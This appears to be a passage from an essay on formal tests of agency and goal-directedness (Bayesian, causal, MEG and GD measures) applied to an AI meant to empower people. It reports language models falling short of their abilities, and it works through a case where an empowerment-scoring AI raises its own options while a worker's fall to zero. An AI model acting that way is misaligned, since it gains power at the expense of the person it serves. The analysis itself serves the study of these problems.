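Orseau and colleagues say that the influence of the prior quickly vanishes as the record gets longer. They are referring to a much larger device mixture, due to Ray Solomonoff, which includes every rule a computer could follow and gives shorter rules more weight. Such a mixture soon learns to predict almost any system, but good predictions don't settle whether the system is an agent. "Keep going" and "get to the eastern balloon" predict the same steps, so no number of steps can separate them, and the conclusion depends on the weights the two rules had at the start. The same is true of a working thermostat. We would learn much more by moving the balloon while the ball was rolling, and the causal definition of agents relies on such experiments.

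Short records cause a related problem. Stating a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the behaviour by more than the length of the goal itself, and a single action leaves almost nothing to shorten. In the corridor, the probability of agency started at 50% and was still exactly 50% after one step. With equal priors, a stone that nobody has ever watched also has a 50% probability of being an agent. If an AI added up every system's empowerment, weighted by this probability, a thousand unexamined thermostats with 1 bit each would contribute 500 bits to the total. A designer could set a lower prior for unfamiliar objects, but a newly arrived person would then start low too, unless the designer had already decided that people are different.

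### A very strong predictor

Nozick's Martians have two advantages over us, knowledge and computing power, and the formal test shows that these have separate effects.

First, more knowledge of a system can shift the test's result towards "device". Suppose the best description of the office worker in terms of her goals gives each of her actions a probability of 90%, and an exact description of her brain predicts every action with certainty. The goal description needs log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, more bits per action than the brain description. Over 100 actions, this shifts the odds towards "device" by a factor of about 38,000.

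Longer descriptions have lower prior weights, however, so an observer who doesn't already know her brain gives the exact description of it a very low weight at first. If that description takes a trillion bits and she performs one action every second, its better predictions need about 200,000 years to make up for the low weight. Any ordinary observer will therefore classify her as an agent. But an observer who already has a scan of her brain can treat the description as given, and may classify her as a device within minutes. Orseau and colleagues let priors depend on the observer's background knowledge, so their method permits this.

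Solomonoff's mixture ignores how long a program takes to run, so it includes devices that contain a complete planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description. The agent description can keep a lead of that size, but the lead can't grow without limit, however long the observer watches.

If the prior instead penalises slow programs, a device that plans is penalised for its calculations, but the agent mixture gets the best action for each goal without a penalty. Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything might then look like an agent, and suggest a handicap that doubles the effective length of each goal's description. The size of the handicap is a further choice, which the behaviour under examination can't determine.

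An AI that worked in the trading company for years would fall somewhere between a human observer and a Martian. As its model of the worker improved, it would need to think less about her goals to predict her, so a test based on its own predictions would give it less reason to count her as an agent. Dennett's reply still applies, because her goals would remain a real pattern in her behaviour. But the AI would have to keep looking for that pattern even after it had found a better way to predict her.

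Dennett also argues that the Martians couldn't entirely avoid the intentional stance. To communicate or make a bet with someone, they would have to treat themselves and the other party as having beliefs and desires. An AI that takes instructions from the worker similarly has to treat her words as expressing something she wants. This requirement doesn't protect a person the AI never needs to talk to.

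The designer could fix the observer in advance, for example as an ordinary person with ordinary knowledge, and tell the AI to use that observer's judgment regardless of what the AI knows. People would then still count as agents as the AI improved. This approach would also mean the designer had chosen the observer partly because it gives the right answer about people.

### The test in the office

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, so applying it to an office takes some extrapolation. The likely verdicts are these:

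| System | Observer with ordinary knowledge | Observer with an exact mechanical description and ample computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Agent | Device, if only the best prediction matters |
| Thermostat | Close to even, so the prior decides | Device, by a small margin |
| Trading script | Device, given a long enough record | Device |
| Language-model assistant | Agent within a task | Device, if only the best prediction matters |
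| Firm | Usually an agent | Device, if the description covers its members |

The number of orders the trading script can place affects its capacity score more than the outcome of this test, where it makes little difference if the script always follows the same short rule. The script might still pass for a while. If the rule is "buy whenever the price falls by 2%" and prices always recover, it does what a profit-seeking trader would do. But if the market changes and the script keeps buying at a loss, when a human trader would presumably stop, each further order is evidence that its goal is not to make money.

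This doesn't require the human to be predictable in detail. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance is bad at predicting exactly what a stock trader will buy or sell. It does better with less specific predictions, for example that a particular trader will not buy utilities today, and those can be enough to reveal a goal.

For the assistant, the result depends largely on which goals the observer considers. Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the goal of predicting text accurately is the best guide to what a sufficiently complex foundation model does before it is adapted to a particular use. A user who has asked an assistant to repair a program will probably predict its behavior better by assuming that its goal is to repair the program, since that goal accounts for many different edits and tests. Because the next user brings another goal, an observer who expects one fixed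 goal would see a long series of errors, as in the grid, while one who allows for switching would see an agent that changes tasks. But even the switching model assumes that changes become rarer over time, which is a poor assumption for an assistant that serves a new user every minute.

The assistant also differs from the worker because an exact mechanical description of it already exists. The developer has a file with all of the model's weights and can run it to see what the assistant will do. On the comparative test, the assistant may therefore be a device to its developer and an agent to its users at the same time, based on the same behaviour.

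A firm is often easier to predict than the people in it. Someone who knows that an airline wants to fill its seats can expect cheaper tickets in a quiet month without knowing who sets the prices, and the prediction still holds if all the staff change. But Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, and a firm's inputs and outputs aren't specified in advance. Before starting the calculation, an observer has to decide whether an employee's email is an action of the firm, the employee or both.

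## Agents as systems that adapt when their actions have different effects

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plug made for the purpose, so a record of the flow gives no reason to treat the two differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, ask what the rock would do if the pipe were wider. It would stay the same size and let the water through. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

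They use this contrast to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Like Dennett, they think agents act for reasons, but they test for those reasons with an experiment. For example, the ball in the corridor is not an agent if it keeps rolling east after someone moves the balloon.

The experiment also works for behaviour too simple for Orseau and colleagues' test, because even a system that makes only one yes-or-no choice can change its policy when circumstances change.

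### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues state the definition using causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, and D is the direction it tries. The floor is icy, so it reaches the square it was aiming for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. The graph is D → X → U.

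D, X and U are object-level variables, which take a new value every time the mouse plays. Each has a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is the slip parameter p for X, the cheese parameter q for U, and the mouse's policy for D. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the law relating altitude to air temperature stays the same however mountainous a country is. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption and allow arrows between mechanisms, because an agent's policy depends on how the rest of the world works.

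The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it tries to go right is

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With the original numbers, this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the chance is the remaining 0.30.

| p | q | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
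| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

When q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change starts going left. An experimenter would learn nothing from a change from 0.9 to 0.6, since going right is still best. The experimenter therefore has to find a change that alters the system's best action, which is easier when the system is a mouse near cheese than when its goals are unknown.

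The mouse must also be able to learn about the change. Suppose it plays many rounds and can adjust only between rounds. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into the habit of going right, that is an object-level intervention. The mouse will go right and miss the cheese whether or not it is an agent. A mechanism intervention changes q in every round, so the mouse has time to discover the change and adapt. The experimenter measures the new policy once the mouse's behaviour has settled.

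### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 tests every pair of variables, including mechanisms. It holds all variables outside the pair fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. For the mouse, it finds the arrows D → X and X → U, and an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs. It also finds that the policy responds to both p and q.

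Those last two arrows mean different things, because the mouse wants the cheese and cares about the ice only as an obstacle. To separate them, Algorithm 1 looks for what Kenton and colleagues call terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

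The arrow from q to the policy passes both tests. The first test requires no cuts because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model. For the second test, the experimenter makes the mouse's final position independent of its choice, perhaps with a conveyor belt, and lets the mouse learn this. The mouse then has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. The arrow from p to the policy fails the first test, because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice if a coin toss decides whether it gets cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up.

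Algorithm 2 identifies agents from the terminal edges. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake, if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm finds one agent with one decision, D, and one utility, U.

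The main theorem is that the two algorithms together recover the true graph, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, if five assumptions hold:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent always responds to a change in the best way available, given what the other agents will do.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
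4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes according to any fixed rule, in a way that the agents can learn about.

With less than this, the algorithms can still find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough and the experimenter can make a change that the agent notices and that alters its best policy. But they may also find decisions that do not exist. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reproduced in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), therefore limits the claim to finding agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

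The assumptions about rational behaviour matter a good deal in the office example. Suppose an engineer builds a thermostat that reverses its switching whenever the room gets colder with the heater on. It seems to adapt to a heater that cools, but it also reverses if the engineer disconnects the heater and opens a window, when nothing it does has any effect. It therefore fails the second test for terminal edges. Now suppose the thermostat's dial no longer works, and the office worker has been told this but still turns it up in cold weeks out of habit. If the test is applied literally, she fails it too, at least for the dial. An experimenter would have to allow for some pointless behaviour in people, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

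### The process that made the system

The ordinary thermostat in the trading company's office fails for a simpler reason. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about such a heater. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

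They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. A robot mouse might train with q = 0.9, learn to go right, and never learn again. If q then falls to 0.1, the robot keeps going right, and its success rate drops from 70% to 30%. Training it again would teach it to go left. Only the training process adapts, so the agent is the system that includes the training, not the frozen policy alone.

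Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It is useful for predicting whether a machine will behave as if it had a goal, but much less useful for deciding which systems to count. Counting the thermostat together with its creation process means counting its designers, who are already on the list as people. Giving the thermostat options would be a poor way for the AI to empower them.

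The idea also applies to living things. When the same researchers presented their work on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Discovering agents*, one commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. A human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A rule for deciding which systems count as agents needs this narrower class, though Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

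Whether a system counts as an agent under this definition depends on how long it has to adapt. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, compares a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that grows thicker fur over many generations. Both adapt, but at very different speeds, and much software falls between the two. If a manufacturer updates its thermostats overnight using data from the previous day, a thermostat that fails the test on Monday may pass it on Tuesday. The modeller decides whether the update counts as part of the thermostat or part of the process that created it.

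### Adapting within a conversation

Like the robot mouse's policy, a language model's weights are fixed between updates. However, its input includes the whole conversation so far, so it can receive information about a change without retraining. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's scale, which ranks agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong at the top, partly because a user can teach them things in the prompt.

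Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give a formal account of such systems, in which the policy receives a description of what has changed as an extra input. They compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn what to do, but she knows about the treatment and adjusts. The rule she uses to make decisions, based on her knowledge and what she is told about the ward, can stay the same. A fixed policy can therefore still adapt, provided that it receives a description of the change.

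Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns systems that adapt extremely well. If a policy stays close to the best possible after every change in a large class, it contains an approximate causal model of its environment, and the approximation becomes exact as the policy approaches perfection. The proof covers only tasks in which the decision does not influence the environment, such as labelling a picture, so it doesn't settle the case of the mouse, which influences its environment by moving to get the cheese. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like the mouse's, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proof.

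Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to influence the environment. They consider a system that can follow many instructions, each made of up to n steps, and whose chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. By offering it choices between pairs of incompatible goals and noting which it pursues, an outsider can work out what its policy implies about the world. For an event with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

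√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the system never falls short (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the limit rises only to about 0.14. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general systems and to systems that see only part of their environment.

This theorem has a different gap, because it assumes that the environment's rules never change. A system might know exactly how slippery the ice is but be unable to notice that the ice has melted. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An assistant's ability to follow thousands of different instructions is therefore weak evidence that it would pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

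Direct experiments are more informative. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran one that closely resembles changing q. On each trial, a person or a language model saw one of four nonsense words and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $5 or $25 and a wrong one earned nothing. At some point, the correct answer for every word switched without warning. A participant who recognised that all the answers had switched could reverse them after a single mistake, while one who had only memorised the answers would have to relearn all four words.

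In some sessions the language models did this. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after the switch, then rose to about 80% on the next trial, which used a different word. People's accuracy rose to over 90%. These figures overstate how well both groups adapted, because Zeng and Wang included only sessions in which accuracy on that next trial was above chance. The share of sessions that met this criterion is a better measure, and it was clearly lower for the models than for people. It was higher for commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for models with downloadable weights, and it rose with size among the downloadable models. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably adapt more often.

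*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It tested Centaur, a language model built to simulate participants in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid out more often. After 50 trials, the better option became the worse one, but Centaur moved away from it only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Payouts were partly random, so one disappointing result was weak evidence that the options had changed, but 50 trials had been enough for Centaur to form a preference.

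Whether this changes the conclusion about frozen policies depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the fixed function from everything the model has read to its next word, no conversation ever changes it. But a person could in principle also be described as a fixed function, from a whole life's experience to the next action, and then nobody would be an agent. The definition therefore needs to divide time into rounds and allow adaptation between them. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations does not qualify as an agent if each conversation is one round, because it starts every round with the same policy, but it often qualifies if each exchange is a round.

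Roman Leventov, a critic in the LessWrong discussion, argued that people can change their policy in response to a single event and that other people take this into account, so a model that holds policies fixed throughout an interaction will misdescribe them. This is a reason to use short rounds for people, and if we accept it, longer rounds for the assistant are hard to justify.

### When a person and an AI want the same thing

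An AI meant to empower others fails most seriously when it works well. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a single utility, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Researchers proposed this as a way to build machines that serve people without anyone having to write down what people want.

Kenton and colleagues run their algorithms on a game with two decisions for the human and two for the robot. They consider Algorithm 1's output correct. All four decisions affect the shared utility, and all four policies would change if the utility depended on the decisions differently, so a terminal edge runs from the utility's mechanism to each policy. Algorithm 2 then groups everything that terminal edges connect. Because the utility connects all four decisions, the algorithm outputs a single agent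 that makes every decision in the game.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the game violates the assumption that each connected group belongs to a single agent. But the method assigns two decisions to different agents only if they serve different goals, and an assistant built to serve a person's goals is meant to have none of its own.

Systems can merge into one agent even if what they care about only partly overlaps. Suppose the office worker cares about a client's welfare and about her own family, and the assistant cares only about the client. The client's welfare connects the assistant's decisions to the worker's, and her decisions connect to her family, so they all become one agent. Two colleagues who both cared about the client for the client's own sake would merge in the same way. If the worker wanted the client to be happy only because of her bonus, and the model included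 the bonus, she would stay separate.

An other-empowerment objective offers some protection against confusing the AI's goal with the worker's. The AI values the worker's options, while she values what she can do with them, so a model with a variable for each may distinguish the two goals. This protection disappears if she also values her freedom for its own sake, as many people do. It may also disappear if the modeller leaves out one of the variables, because the algorithm then treats the nearest included variable as the goal.

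The AI's score is supposed to include every agent except the AI. Once the algorithm has merged the AI with the worker, someone must decide whether the combined agent counts as the AI or as another agent.

If the worker and the AI together count as the AI, the worker's empowerment drops out of the score, and the AI has no reason to protect the person it serves best. If the pair counts as somebody else, the AI should increase its own options as well as the worker's. Suppose the worker has 4 options, or 2 bits, and the AI has 1,024, or 10 bits. If their actions have separate and certain effects, the pair has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. If a change left the worker with one option and gave the AI eight times as many as before, the pair would have 8,192 combinations, or 13 bits. The score would rise by 1 bit while the worker's own empowerment fell to zero. The AI would not need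 a hidden motive to make this change, because it would raise the score by calculating accurately with the wrong list of agents.

Kenton and colleagues hope that a condition called sufficient recall could separate agents that share a utility. A group of decisions has sufficient recall if the dependences among their policies aren't circular. A single agent with a good memory meets this condition. Its earlier choices depend on how it will act later, but its later choices don't depend on its earlier policy, because it remembers what it saw and did. The human and the robot don't meet the condition, because the robot must know the human's policy to interpret what the human does, and the human's best policy depends on how the robot will interpret it. This circular dependence would show that the algorithm had merged two agents.

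The condition could split one agent into two or merge two into one. A forgetful person who has to guess why she left herself a note has circles among her own decisions, so the condition could count her as two agents. The circle between human and robot exists only because the robot doesn't fully know the human's preferences and has to infer them from her policy. If it came to know them completely, the circle would disappear and the pair would look like one agent again, so the repair would work least well for an AI that understood the person best.

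Another failure in *Discovering Agents* removes an agent from the graph. This happens when one agent's choice affects only the other's utility, and its own utility depends on what the other does. Suppose the owner of a small business sets a worker's pay each month before seeing how hard she has worked. Her effort cannot change that month's pay, but a habit of slacking would eventually lead the owner to pay her less. Because the algorithm holds the owner's policy fixed while it tests hers, it removes the only way she can influence her pay. It identifies the owner's decision but classifies both the worker's effort and her pay as chance variables. People whose influence depends on how someone more powerful reacts to them are in this position fairly often, and they are among those an empowering AI should presumably help.

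### Testing people and firms

Even the mouse example takes many experiments. If each mechanism is limited to deterministic rules and Algorithm 1 has to try every combination, it needs up to 640 set-ups for the six variables before it starts looking for terminal edges. A chain of ten yes-or-no variables would need about 4.2 billion. Each set-up has to run until the mouse's behaviour settles, and an exact measurement would take infinitely many rounds. Faster procedures exist, but they usually rely on further assumptions.

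In the LessWrong discussion, Zachary Kenton suggested that a modeller could save effort by merging variables. He expected the merged model to still show whether a system contains any agency, but not the exact number of agents, since a learning program that appears as two agents in a detailed model can appear as one in a coarser one. That would be acceptable for many safety questions, but an AI that adds up empowerment across agents needs the exact number.

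People are easy to test in one respect, because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. But to learn whether the worker wants her salary for its own sake, the experimenter would have to stop it from buying anything. To confirm that her requests for heating are decisions, the experimenter has to disconnect them from everything they affect, tell her so, and see whether she stops adjusting them to the temperature. During the test, her empowerment through those requests is zero. To verify that people are agents before empowering them, an AI would therefore first have to take away some of their power.

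The AI could ask possible agents what they would do if their actions had different effects. This is easy and harmless, but a language model can answer fluently even if it would behave differently. The AI could also predict how people would respond, but its conclusion would then depend on how accurately it models them.

A firm is harder to test than a person because an experimenter would have to change how customers respond to prices, make sure the managers noticed, and hold the policies of competitors and suppliers fixed. In practice, economists wait for a new tax or a shortage to do part of this. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data throughout and leave the question of when observation alone would be enough to future work.

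Software is far easier to test for agency than people are, because a developer can copy a trading script or an assistant, place it in a simulated market and change the rules thousands of times in an afternoon. An AI that weighted each system by the evidence for its agency could therefore become certain whether many programs are agents while still unsure about most people.

Leventov objected that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it or observe it separately from the variable it governs. Everitt replied that the experiments matter mainly because someone could run them in principle, which helps to make vague arguments precise. He also wrote that a "magical algorithm" for listing every agent in an environment was "not possible, at least not yet".

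The method has been useful in this more modest role. Earlier work had concluded that a recommender system scored on predicted clicks, rather than actual ones, would have no incentive to change its users' opinions. Without running an experiment, Kenton and colleagues considered what would happen if people reacted differently to the recommendations. If the predictions come from a model trained on past users, both the predictions and the recommender's policy would change, so the recommender may be steering opinions after all. But an AI that must empower every agent around it needs the list of agents that Everitt said was out of reach.

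### The five cases

| System | On its own | Together with its creation process |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Agent | Agent |
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Agent, because its designers would adapt |
| Trading script | Not an agent | Agent, because its programmer would adapt |
| Language-model assistant | Agent in conversations where it learns of the change and adapts | Agent, because its training would adapt |
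| Firm | Agent, if its managers learn of the change | Agent |

The definition correctly distinguishes the trading script from a human trader at the same terminal, which channel capacity could not do. If the exchange began to execute every purchase as a sale, the script would keep sending the same orders, while the trader would reverse hers as soon as she heard about the change.

The firm passes this test as easily as the worker does, if the modeller treats its prices and contracts as its own actions. But employees who valued the firm's success for its own sake would merge with it, just as the worker merges with her assistant.

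The test allows only a pass or a fail, which suits the assistant poorly. The same model may adapt after a mistake in one conversation and carry on unchanged in the next.

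## Measuring goal-directedness by degree

A language-model assistant that adapts in one conversation and not in the next might reasonably count partly as an agent. An AI could account for this by multiplying each system's empowerment by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how goal-directed the system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that could serve as the weight, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Following Dennett, it scores a system by how well a goal predicts what the system does. One aim of MEG was to replace the causal definition's yes-or-no answer with a scale.

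### From behaviour to a score

In the example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. The calculation begins with a utility function, U, which is +1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and −1 if it misses.

Next comes a model of what a mouse that pursued U would do. A clumsy mouse may still want cheese, so the model has to cover every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these "soft-optimal" policies have the form

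π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the system observes, d is an action, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The rationality parameter β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the mouse picks at random, at large β it nearly always picks the better direction, and at negative β it prefers the worse one. In tasks with many decisions, the value of an action also includes what can follow from it, calculated backwards from the last decision.

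The last two steps are to find the β that best predicts the real behaviour and to compare that prediction with uniform guessing:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions, n is the number of actions available at each one, and the average is over what the system actually does.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

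0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ −0.26 − 0.46 + 1 = 0.28 bits

| How often the mouse takes the better option | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero when the system's decisions cannot affect the utility. They also prove that the score always lies between zero and the sum of log n over all the decisions. Uniformly random behaviour scores zero, and a system gets the maximum if each decision has only one best action and the system always takes it.

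A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such a consistent result is unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that a minus sign would distinguish this mouse from one that seeks the cheese. The unsigned score seems right for deciding which systems count as agents, because a mouse that avoids cheese also has a goal.

### Full marks for the thermostat

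If U rewards a comfortable room, the thermostat takes the better option every time, so it scores 1 bit, the maximum for its one decision. MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. The Bayesian device-or-agent test gave the thermostat nearly even odds because it included a mechanical rule as an alternative.

The total also grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that makes a choice every minute scores 1,440 bits a day, far more than a person who makes a few hundred choices. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and a system that makes more decisions provides more evidence. A designer who wants a weight between 0 and 1 therefore has to divide each system's total by the maximum possible for its number of decisions. The thermostat then has a weight of 1, and an office worker who takes the better option 80% of the time has a weight of 0.28.

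As a possible remedy, MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating the score in altered environments as well as the usual one, but they leave this to future work. Suppose the heater cools the room in half of the tests, and U still depends on the temperature. The thermostat is then right half the time and scores 0, while a worker who is told which heater she has can still score close to 1 bit. But if only one heater in ten were altered, the thermostat would still score 0.53 bits, so its weight would depend on how many altered heaters the designer included.

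### Results from a small grid

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a simulated agent walks from one corner to another beside a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They scored each policy twice, once against the goal it was built for and once against whichever utility function a neural network found to fit best. The scores below are in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

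| Size of the goal | Score for the real goal | Best score the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal, but the score for the real goal mostly falls as the goal grows, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The network's score stays high because an agent with a large goal heads for the nearest part of it, so its behavior looks like that of an agent that wants only those squares. In the first row, the network scored lower than the real goal, even though the real goal was among the functions it searched. Such a search can stop before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower limit.

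In a second experiment, the agent took some of its moves at random. With one random move in ten, the score for the real goal was only 2.4, and with five in ten it was 0.2. The first drop is surprisingly steep, probably because soft-optimal policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while an agent moving at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as away from it.

The same thing would happen to a person. Someone who picks the worse option in 10% of her two-way choices scores 0.53 bits per choice if all the choices matter equally. If half of them matter ten times as much as the rest and she errs just as often in both kinds, no single β fits well, and her score falls to about 0.33 bits.

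### Objections from altered mazes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of its argument uses examples that change the mouse's maze, and we can check these against the propositions.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders about behaves just like one that is doing its best to find cheese, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. But when every policy earns the same utility, the only soft-optimal policy is uniform guessing, and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that all behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese, since no mouse can do better. That is true, but only because no behaviour counts as directed towards the cheese at all. The objection still has some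 force, because a mouse desperate for cheese also scores 0, and the prisoner pacing round a cell was in much the same position. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

Replacing the mouse with a stone also causes no problem. A stone has only one action, so its maximum is log 1 = 0. A designer who divides by the maximum would have to set the stone's weight to zero by hand, because dividing by zero is undefined.

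In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proposition about influence may or may not apply, depending on how the modeller draws the graph. The proof requires only that all policies achieve the same utility, so the mouse scores 0 for goal-directedness towards ending up in the hole. But if the modeller lets U depend on the route, a mouse that always falls in from the left scores 1 bit.

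The objection about two mice is harder to answer. Each can smell the cheese and respond to the other, so neither has a best move until we know how the other will reason. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this makes the calculation impractical. A modeller can avoid the problem by holding one mouse's policy fixed and scoring the other, but a real rival would respond, and none of the propositions covers a rival that does. Suppose one mouse gets the cheese if they choose different directions and the other gets it if they choose the same one. The safest strategy for each against a clever opponent is to choose at random, so two perfectly rational mice would both score 0. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker who had both learned to be unpredictable would also score 0.

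Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems supports the objection. If the mouse's position determines whether it eats, then its score for reaching the position is at least as high as its score for eating, so the measure can't identify which of the two it wants. The choice of description matters even to an AI that only needs a weight, because the agent with the four-square goal scored 18.9 under one description of its goal and 35.4 under another. At the extreme, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so a trading script that places the same order every morning counts as perfectly directed towards placing that order.

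Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject such measurements, but they think each one describes how well a system fits a particular model. The CliffWorld results support this view, at least for the choice of goal.

### Willingness and ability in language models

An assistant's score depends heavily on the choice of goal. Suppose users ask it for a summary half the time and a translation half the time, and it always does as they ask. If U depends only on which text it produces, the assistant seems to have no preference and scores 0. If U also depends on the request, it scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction in U for such systems.

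A low score can still mean two different things, since a system may fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a different formula:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, and it can use a noisy measuring tool any number of times. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm, its GD is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures only well enough to reach 16 cm has a GD of 1 if it averages 16 cm.

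To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated a model that used all of them fully. Every model they tested measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a tower from one measurement per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores. However, the models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the formula measures a stable trait.

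A person with limited abilities would fare better under GD than under MEG, because she can score 1 by doing her best. But GD measures effort towards a goal that the experimenter sets. The office worker might find stacking blocks pointless and score close to 0, while a thermostat set to hold 20 degrees would score 1. GD can also be too high if a system doesn't use its full ability in the separate tests, because its ability is then underestimated.

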